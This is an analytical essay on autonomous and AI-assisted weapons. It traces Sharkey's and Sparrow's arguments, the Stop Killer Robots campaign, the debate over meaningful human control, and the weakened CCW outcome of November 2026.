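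Maven reached Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports Airwars' figures for the two years before and the two years after. Alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. Civilians were among the reported casualties in about one strike in seven before and more than one in five after. These figures provide no evidence that AI made the strikes more discriminating, but they don't show that AI caused the extra deaths either. Donald Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia earlier in 2017, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which attacks used AI.

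American forces used such systems on a much larger scale in their 2026 attack on Iran. US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Palantir's Maven software, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that AI helped American forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one target every 86 seconds, although many people can review targets at once and planners may have prepared some of them long before. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to guarantee control over targeting decisions.

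One strike in that war hit a school in Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This outside expert's opinion does not establish that AI selected the school.

People approved the targets in all these cases. A Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 came closer to an autonomous weapon. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, the drone carried a camera and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna for contacting an operator. Ukrainian investigators believe that someone programmed it to fly to the petrol station, where it picked out a propane tank by itself. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills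 three Ukrainians* that the computer costs a few hundred dollars and that buyers can get it through resale markets, although Nvidia does not sell it in Russia.

Sparrow, interviewed for Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), doubted that the drone was fully autonomous, because people had chosen the petrol station and decided that the drone should attack gas tanks. The drone resembles a BLU-108 with better recognition. If the investigators are right, it hit the kind of object its makers had trained it to hit, and better discrimination would not have saved the three people, because those who launched it had chosen a place that civilians use.

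### Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage

Even a machine that recognised every civilian would have to judge whether attacking a real target was worth the civilian deaths it would cause. Sharkey argues that a machine could not do this, because there is no common unit for a child's life and the killing of an insurgent, and a computer cannot calculate whether harm is "excessive in relation to" the military advantage. In his 2012 article, he separates the easy problem of choosing the bomb that does least damage around the target from the hard problem of deciding whether to attack at all. Software can already help with the easy problem, so that an attack near a school of 200 children might kill fifty of them instead of all.

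The information about targets is also uncertain. Sharkey retells the journalist Seymour Hersh's account of CIA drone operators in Afghanistan who mistook a man for Osama bin Laden. Their missile killed three people, later reported to be local men collecting scrap metal. Informants can also lie. During the Vietnam War, South Vietnamese officials put people on an American assassination list to settle family quarrels or escape gambling debts. Any estimate of military advantage therefore has to allow for the chance that the target isn't there or is the wrong person.

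These are human mistakes, so they show that the judgement is hard for everyone. Armies do sometimes turn that judgement into a number. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes they expected to kill about thirty or more civilians. Abraham's sources said that Israeli officers could accept fifteen or twenty civilian deaths for one junior Hamas fighter. A machine could easily apply such a limit. The people who set the limit have to answer the moral question of whether it is defensible, and if they set it too high, applying it quickly to thousands of targets would multiply the harm.

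Sharkey makes two careless errors in his legal and moral groundwork. His mistaken "or" in the doctrine of double effect would excuse every civilian death a robot caused, since a machine has no intentions. He also confuses two legal rules. In the American legal review of new weapons, officials check whether a weapon causes needless suffering. This test is meant mainly to protect combatants from weapons such as poison, whereas the proportionality rule protects civilians and applies to each attack. Sharkey treats the test as the proportionality rule and later looks for a single measure of "needless, superfluous, or disproportionate suffering". A robot firing ordinary bullets could pass the test for needless suffering and still kill far too many civilians. His main point still holds, since neither rule has an agreed formula.

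### Who is responsible

Sharkey adapts his responsibility argument from Sparrow's 2007 paper. Sparrow considers a machine that learns and acts for its own reasons, and asks who should stand trial if it bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The designers could not predict what it would learn. The commander did not order the attack, and the machine's independence makes it more like a disobedient subordinate than an artillery shell. The machine itself can't be punished. Sparrow concludes that nobody is responsible, and that it is wrong to fight with weapons that will regularly kill in this way. Sharkey agrees that the machine can't be punished, since it would care no more about being switched off than his washing machine would. But he finds many people to blame, and says only that dividing the blame among them would be difficult. That is a weaker claim than Sparrow's, and courts already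 divide blame in complicated accidents.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, deny that Sparrow's gap exists. They compare the robot to a child soldier, who may be too young to be fully blamed for a killing. The adults who armed the child are plainly responsible, and Simpson and Müller argue that people who deploy a robot unfit to decide whether to kill are responsible too.

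Simpson and Müller do find a smaller gap in responsibility. Engineers build a bridge to withstand specified loads and weather, and if a once-in-300-years flood brings it down, perhaps nobody is to blame. They call the required reliability a tolerance level. For an autonomous weapon, regulators would set the level, engineers would have to meet it and commanders would have to stay within the approved conditions of use. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If they all did their jobs, a few civilians might still die through no one's fault.

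They consider that acceptable on two conditions. The weapon must expose enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. They compare this to a dam that could collapse but still makes the villagers below safer by preventing floods. They favor regulating such weapons over banning them.

This is a good answer to Sharkey on blame, but it depends on measurements that armies mostly keep secret. It also compares two ways of fighting the same war. If armed robots made that war easier to start, the fair comparison for civilians is with peace. Simpson and Müller call this objection serious but don't resolve it.

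### Limiting the targets or programming the rules

J. S. Canning, a Navy engineer, wanted to avoid most of the discrimination problem by limiting the targets. He proposed to "let men target men" and "let machines target other machines". Sharkey replies that a robot usually can't hit a weapon without hitting the person holding it, and may not recognise a weapon at all. He imagines a robot killing a little girl who points her ice cream at it. An enemy could also put weapons on the roof of a hospital to draw fire. Sharkey says the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it, has this weakness because it can't tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or a school.

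These replies are convincing for fighting in a street, but much less so for fighting on the open sea. Sparrow points out that submarine warfare involves few civilians, and that targets are also fairly easy to recognise in air combat and in attacks on artillery or air defences. Canning's slogan is still misleading because submarines have crews, though those crews are combatants.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin wanted to give armed robots an "artificial conscience", software that would encode the laws of war and an army's own orders as prohibitions and obligations, and block any attack that violated them. In an example from *The Economist*, a drone waits to fire at a car full of terrorists until the car has passed a bus full of schoolchildren. Sharkey asks how the drone would know that the bus did not contain guards. Arkin's software would rely on another system to identify people correctly, so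 it does not solve the problem of telling combatants from civilians. Sharkey adds that laws need interpretation.

Sharkey also objects to the words used to describe these robots. In *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), he and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman examine Arkin's proposal to give robots guilt. The "guilt" is a single number that rises whenever a person reports a violation, and the robot stops firing when the number passes a set limit. They think "weapons disabler" would be a more accurate name. Such a cutoff might still save lives, and Sharkey says in the chapter that the real value of Arkin's work would be to add safety constraints to armed robots.

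Arkin's stronger defence is that a robot need only behave better than soldiers do. As Sparrow summarises it, a robot can take more risks to be sure of its target because it has no life to lose. It also feels neither fear nor anger, and can quickly combine information from many sensors. To support the comparison, Arkin cites a 2006 army survey that found worrying attitudes and conduct among American troops in Iraq. Sharkey would rather spend the money on training and supervising the troops, but an army could do that and fund robots as well.

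Sparrow objects that soldiers' actual conduct is the wrong standard for judging robots. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by saying that others kill three. Sparrow is right about blame, but a civilian would still have good reason to prefer to face the force that kills two. That reason favors robots only if they kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, and the public figures for Lavender and Maven do not show that.

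Sparrow nevertheless accepts that robots could discriminate well enough in some settings, such as attacks on ships, tanks or aircraft within a defined area. He still supports a ban. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he argues that even in war a killer must treat the enemy as a person, and that when a robot chooses the target, nobody has considered that person. He concedes that the argument is weaker if the robot is only a tool of whoever sent it, because convention then partly determines what counts as respect. Simpson and Müller reply that conventions change. Few people now think artillery is disrespectful, although its crews rarely see the people they kill, and robots may come to seem just as ordinary.

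## From the chapter to ICRAC and Stop Killer Robots

By then, Sparrow had been campaigning alongside Sharkey for years. In September 2009 they founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro. Sharkey told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that he first warned the public about autonomous weapons in the *Guardian* in 2007.

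In ICRAC's first mission statement, the founders called for urgent international talks on arms control for military robots. They wanted the talks to consider a prohibition on armed autonomous systems, because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people", and the danger that robots would lower the threshold of armed conflict. They also listed limits on the range and weapons of machines with a person in the loop, so the talks would cover remotely piloted drones as well. The founders were more open about a prohibition than Sharkey is in the chapter, which came out later and in which he asks only for discussion and limits.

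Seven organisations, including ICRAC, formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012. That November, Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a pre-emptive ban in its report *Losing Humanity*. The campaign launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013 under a steering committee of nine organisations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus*. A month later Christof Heyns, Alston's successor as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, called for national moratoria. In November, 117 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold a meeting of experts, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. The CCW restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, and its parties decide by consensus.

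### How much was Sharkey's doing?

The strongest claims for Sharkey's influence come from his own university. The University of Sheffield's *Shaping international policy and public debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* is a case study for the national assessment that helps determine British universities' research funding, so Sheffield had a reason to claim as much as it could. The case study describes the CCW's 2013 decision as largely a response to Sharkey's campaigning and to two UN reports, from 2010 and 2013, for which he provided "key evidence". Some of the supporting evidence consists of confidential testimonials, which outsiders can't check.

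Heyns says in the Institute for International and Comparative Law in Africa's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems* that he got some of his best ideas from colleagues in Pretoria. He also consulted specialists in New York and Florence. His account is compatible with Sheffield's, but it makes Sharkey one of many advisers.

Sheffield also reports that the campaign grew from 7 organisations to 172, in 65 countries, by 2020. Sharkey's research may have helped, but so did funding from anonymous donors based in Geneva. They provided nearly all the campaign's funds, which came to $1.3 million in 2019–20, and Sheffield credits Sharkey with helping to win them over. In Britain, Sharkey's evidence led a Lords committee to recommend in 2018 that the Ministry of Defence change its unusual definition of an autonomous weapon, but the ministry declined.

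Sharkey spoke as an invited expert at the first CCW meeting in 2014 and represented ICRAC at every meeting up to 2019. His chapter also reached the campaign directly through Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, which quotes it for the claim that people understand one another in a way machines cannot.

### What the campaign kept and what it left out

Human Rights Watch kept most of the chapter's case against autonomous weapons, including the difficulty of holding anyone accountable. It also adapted Sharkey's worry that distance would weaken an operator's reluctance to kill, objecting instead that a machine has no such reluctance. The adapted argument no longer applies to remotely piloted drones.

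The argument that robots lower the barrier to war is harder to limit to autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* includes it and illustrates it with American drone campaigns. Heyns also makes it in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. In a passage that the blog Rough Type quotes at length, he warns that a public spared the human toll of war may become "increasingly disengaged" and leave the use of force to the state as a financial or diplomatic question. Armed conflict might then become normal rather than a last resort.

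Heyns recognized the objection that the same reasoning would condemn drones and high-altitude bombing. He answered that when one side runs no risk, it is doubtful whether the fighting still counts as war. He added that if a government lacks support for a ground invasion, the alternative to unmanned weapons may be to use no force at all. Both answers also apply to a drone flown from Nevada, yet the moratoria he proposed covered only autonomous weapons.

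The campaign also distinguished autonomous weapons from armed drones, probably for tactical reasons. The United States, Britain and Israel already relied on armed drones and other governments wanted them, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would require states to give up something most of them did not yet have. States had also set a precedent in 1995 by banning blinding lasers under the CCW before any army regularly used them.

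But this choice left out much of what had worried Sharkey. Even if the campaign got everything it asked for, a president could still order more drone strikes in the weeks before an election. In Sharkey's one-page brief on "killer robots", which draws on expert meetings of 2014, the lower threshold for war is reduced to half a sentence at the end of a list of security problems. He did not mention the threshold in his 2023 evidence to the Lords, though the peers did not ask about it.

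### From what machines cannot do to what they should not decide

The brief begins with the moral claim that delegating the decision to kill to a machine "crosses a fundamental moral line". The technical objections come second, and Sharkey concedes that machines will gradually get better at telling civilians from combatants. He published an article called *Why Robots Should Not Be Delegated with the Decision to Kill* in 2017, and in 2023 he told the Lords that this delegation was "a key factor" for him.

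The belief that machines should not decide to kill people was already in ICRAC's mission statement, but more of the case came to rest on it. Unlike claims about what machines cannot do, this moral claim does not weaken as the technology improves. Its supporters still have to explain why a death chosen by software is worse than one caused by a badly aimed shell.

In *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee*, Asaro (2025) gave ICRAC's answer to UN delegates. He argued that weighing lives against a military objective is a moral judgement, that only a moral agent can make it, and that any life an algorithm decides to take is "by definition, taken arbitrarily". The argument depends on this definition, and someone who thinks the commander who launched the weapon made the moral decision will not accept it. Asaro also does not discuss the possibility that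 autonomous weapons might someday kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, in which case a ban based on this argument would lead to more civilian deaths.

Sharkey kept making the technical case. He told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee about US marines in Afghanistan who had raised their guns at insurgents in an alley, then saw that the insurgents were carrying a coffin, took off their helmets and let them pass. He said an autonomous weapon would probably have killed them all, and that if an army trained it to spare people with coffins, "all insurgents would be carrying coffins". This example is stronger than the burial example in the chapter because it involves an enemy who adapts, a problem that more training data can't fully solve.

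### Which autonomous weapons are acceptable

Sharkey did not ask the Lords to ban every weapon that fires by itself. He accepted systems that shoot down incoming munitions, such as the Phalanx gun on warships and Israel's Iron Dome, which he said "sense and react to military objects". His test case was MANTIS, a German gun that destroys mortar shells in flight. According to the manufacturer's small print, the system can also work out where a shell came from. Sharkey said that if it fired back at that spot by itself, it would become the kind of autonomous weapon he opposed, because nobody would have checked whether the mortar was in the middle of a village.

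The line is sensible, though defensive systems can kill people too. In 2003, American Patriot batteries mistook two friendly aircraft for enemy missiles or their launchers and killed three airmen.

ICRAC now accepts somewhat more than this. Asaro's statement follows a two-tier approach from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which is unrelated to ICRAC. A carefully regulated weapon under human supervision could select targets that are military by nature, such as military vehicles, even if people inside them may die. It could never target people directly. This is close to Canning's proposal to let machines target machines. A rule limited to vehicles and installations avoids Sharkey's objection about the person holding the weapon, but not the problem of children climbing on an old tank.

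### Meaningful human control

The campaign demands meaningful human control over everything it would still allow, meaning that a person must understand and decide on each use of force. The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013. Sharkey tried to define it precisely, using research on how people supervise machines, first in a 2014 paper and then in guidelines he wrote for ICRAC in 2018. He distinguishes five levels of control.

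| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person studies the target, then starts the attack | Best |
| 2 | Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person has time to deliberate |
| 3 | Software picks one target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software picks the target and a person has a short time to veto | Unacceptable |
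| 5 | Software picks the target and attacks | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3 on psychological grounds. Quick, automatic thinking, unlike slow deliberation, tends to suppress doubt and ignore missing evidence. Someone who sees a single recommendation and has little time will usually accept it. The officers who reportedly spent twenty seconds on each name from Lavender were working at level 3, so Sharkey's standard would rule out their procedure even though a person approved every target.

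At level 1, Sharkey wants the commander to be fully aware of the situation in the target area when the attack begins, and able to notice changes and call off the attack. A drone crew that has watched a house for days can meet this standard better than an artillery crew. In 2015 the defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre objected that some definitions of meaningful human control require more control than soldiers have ever had in war. Taken literally, Sharkey's conditions would forbid much ordinary shelling.

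The University of Sheffield says the 2018 guidelines led the CCW's experts to include meaningful human control in their draft principles. The eleven principles that states adopted in 2019 require human responsibility and mention "human-machine interaction", but don't contain the phrase "meaningful human control".

### The case against a ban

The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman made the best-known case against a ban in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They argued that armies would automate weapons in small steps, so a treaty would have no obvious place to draw the line. They also argued that the states most interested in such weapons would refuse to join or would cheat, and that a ban might deprive armies of weapons that harm fewer civilians. They preferred to apply the existing laws of war, with legal reviews of each new weapon and standards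 that states would develop together over time.

Human Rights Watch (2014) published a paper to answer arguments of this kind. Richard Moyes of Article 36, who was coordinating Stop Killer Robots, gave the Lords a fuller reply in 2023. He proposed that the law require users to understand what will trigger a weapon and to limit how long and over what area it operates, without defining a level of technology. Weapons that make this impossible would be illegal, as would any that target people. His proposal answers the problem of small steps well, and it revives the limit on range that Sharkey had wanted since the BLU-108.

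Moyes and Sharkey also doubted that legal reviews would be adequate. A peer on the committee said that only about eight of the 174 states bound to review new weapons seemed to do so, while Sharkey estimated that about twelve were able to. Britain publishes nothing about its reviews, so other countries can't learn from them or check them. Sharkey added that nobody has a formal method for testing how an autonomous weapon will behave in battle, particularly against other military systems. Moyes's deeper objection was that a review only compares a weapon with existing law, which sets no standard for how well a user must understand the weapon.

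Neither man had as good an answer on enforcement. Ukrainian investigators could infer that the Zaporizhzhia drone had no operator because it had no antenna, but a drone with an antenna may still choose its own targets. Moyes pointed to the treaty banning antipersonnel landmines, whose negotiators refused to exempt "smart" mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia moved to leave it. The treaty still cut the use of mines for decades, so a treaty can achieve something without the great powers, but the withdrawals make the precedent less encouraging than it was in 2023.

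### The November 2026 decision

Moyes expected an international treaty within three to five years. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC renewed a joint appeal for binding rules, warning that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line" by letting machines target people. Keaten (2026) reported in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* that they did not ask for a blanket ban. They saw the CCW's review conference that November as the best opportunity for binding rules.

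The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to continue informally. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. By the middle of the week, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

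Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text then became weaker. Most states had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday this became a "framework protocol", which hardly anyone could explain, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed. The 128 parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and a group of government experts will report back in 2028.

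Russia was not the only obstacle. Stanciuc notes that two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. In 2023 Sharkey had complained to the Lords that British diplomats tended to follow the Americans and that he often saw the two delegations "huddled in a corner".

The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, told AFP that the next stage should work out which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states can regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. The campaigners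 read the text more accurately, because any one state can still veto a binding agreement in 2028.

Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. The campaign had been looking for a government to sponsor a separate treaty since at least 2020. Such a treaty would not need Russian or American consent, but it would bind only the countries that joined.
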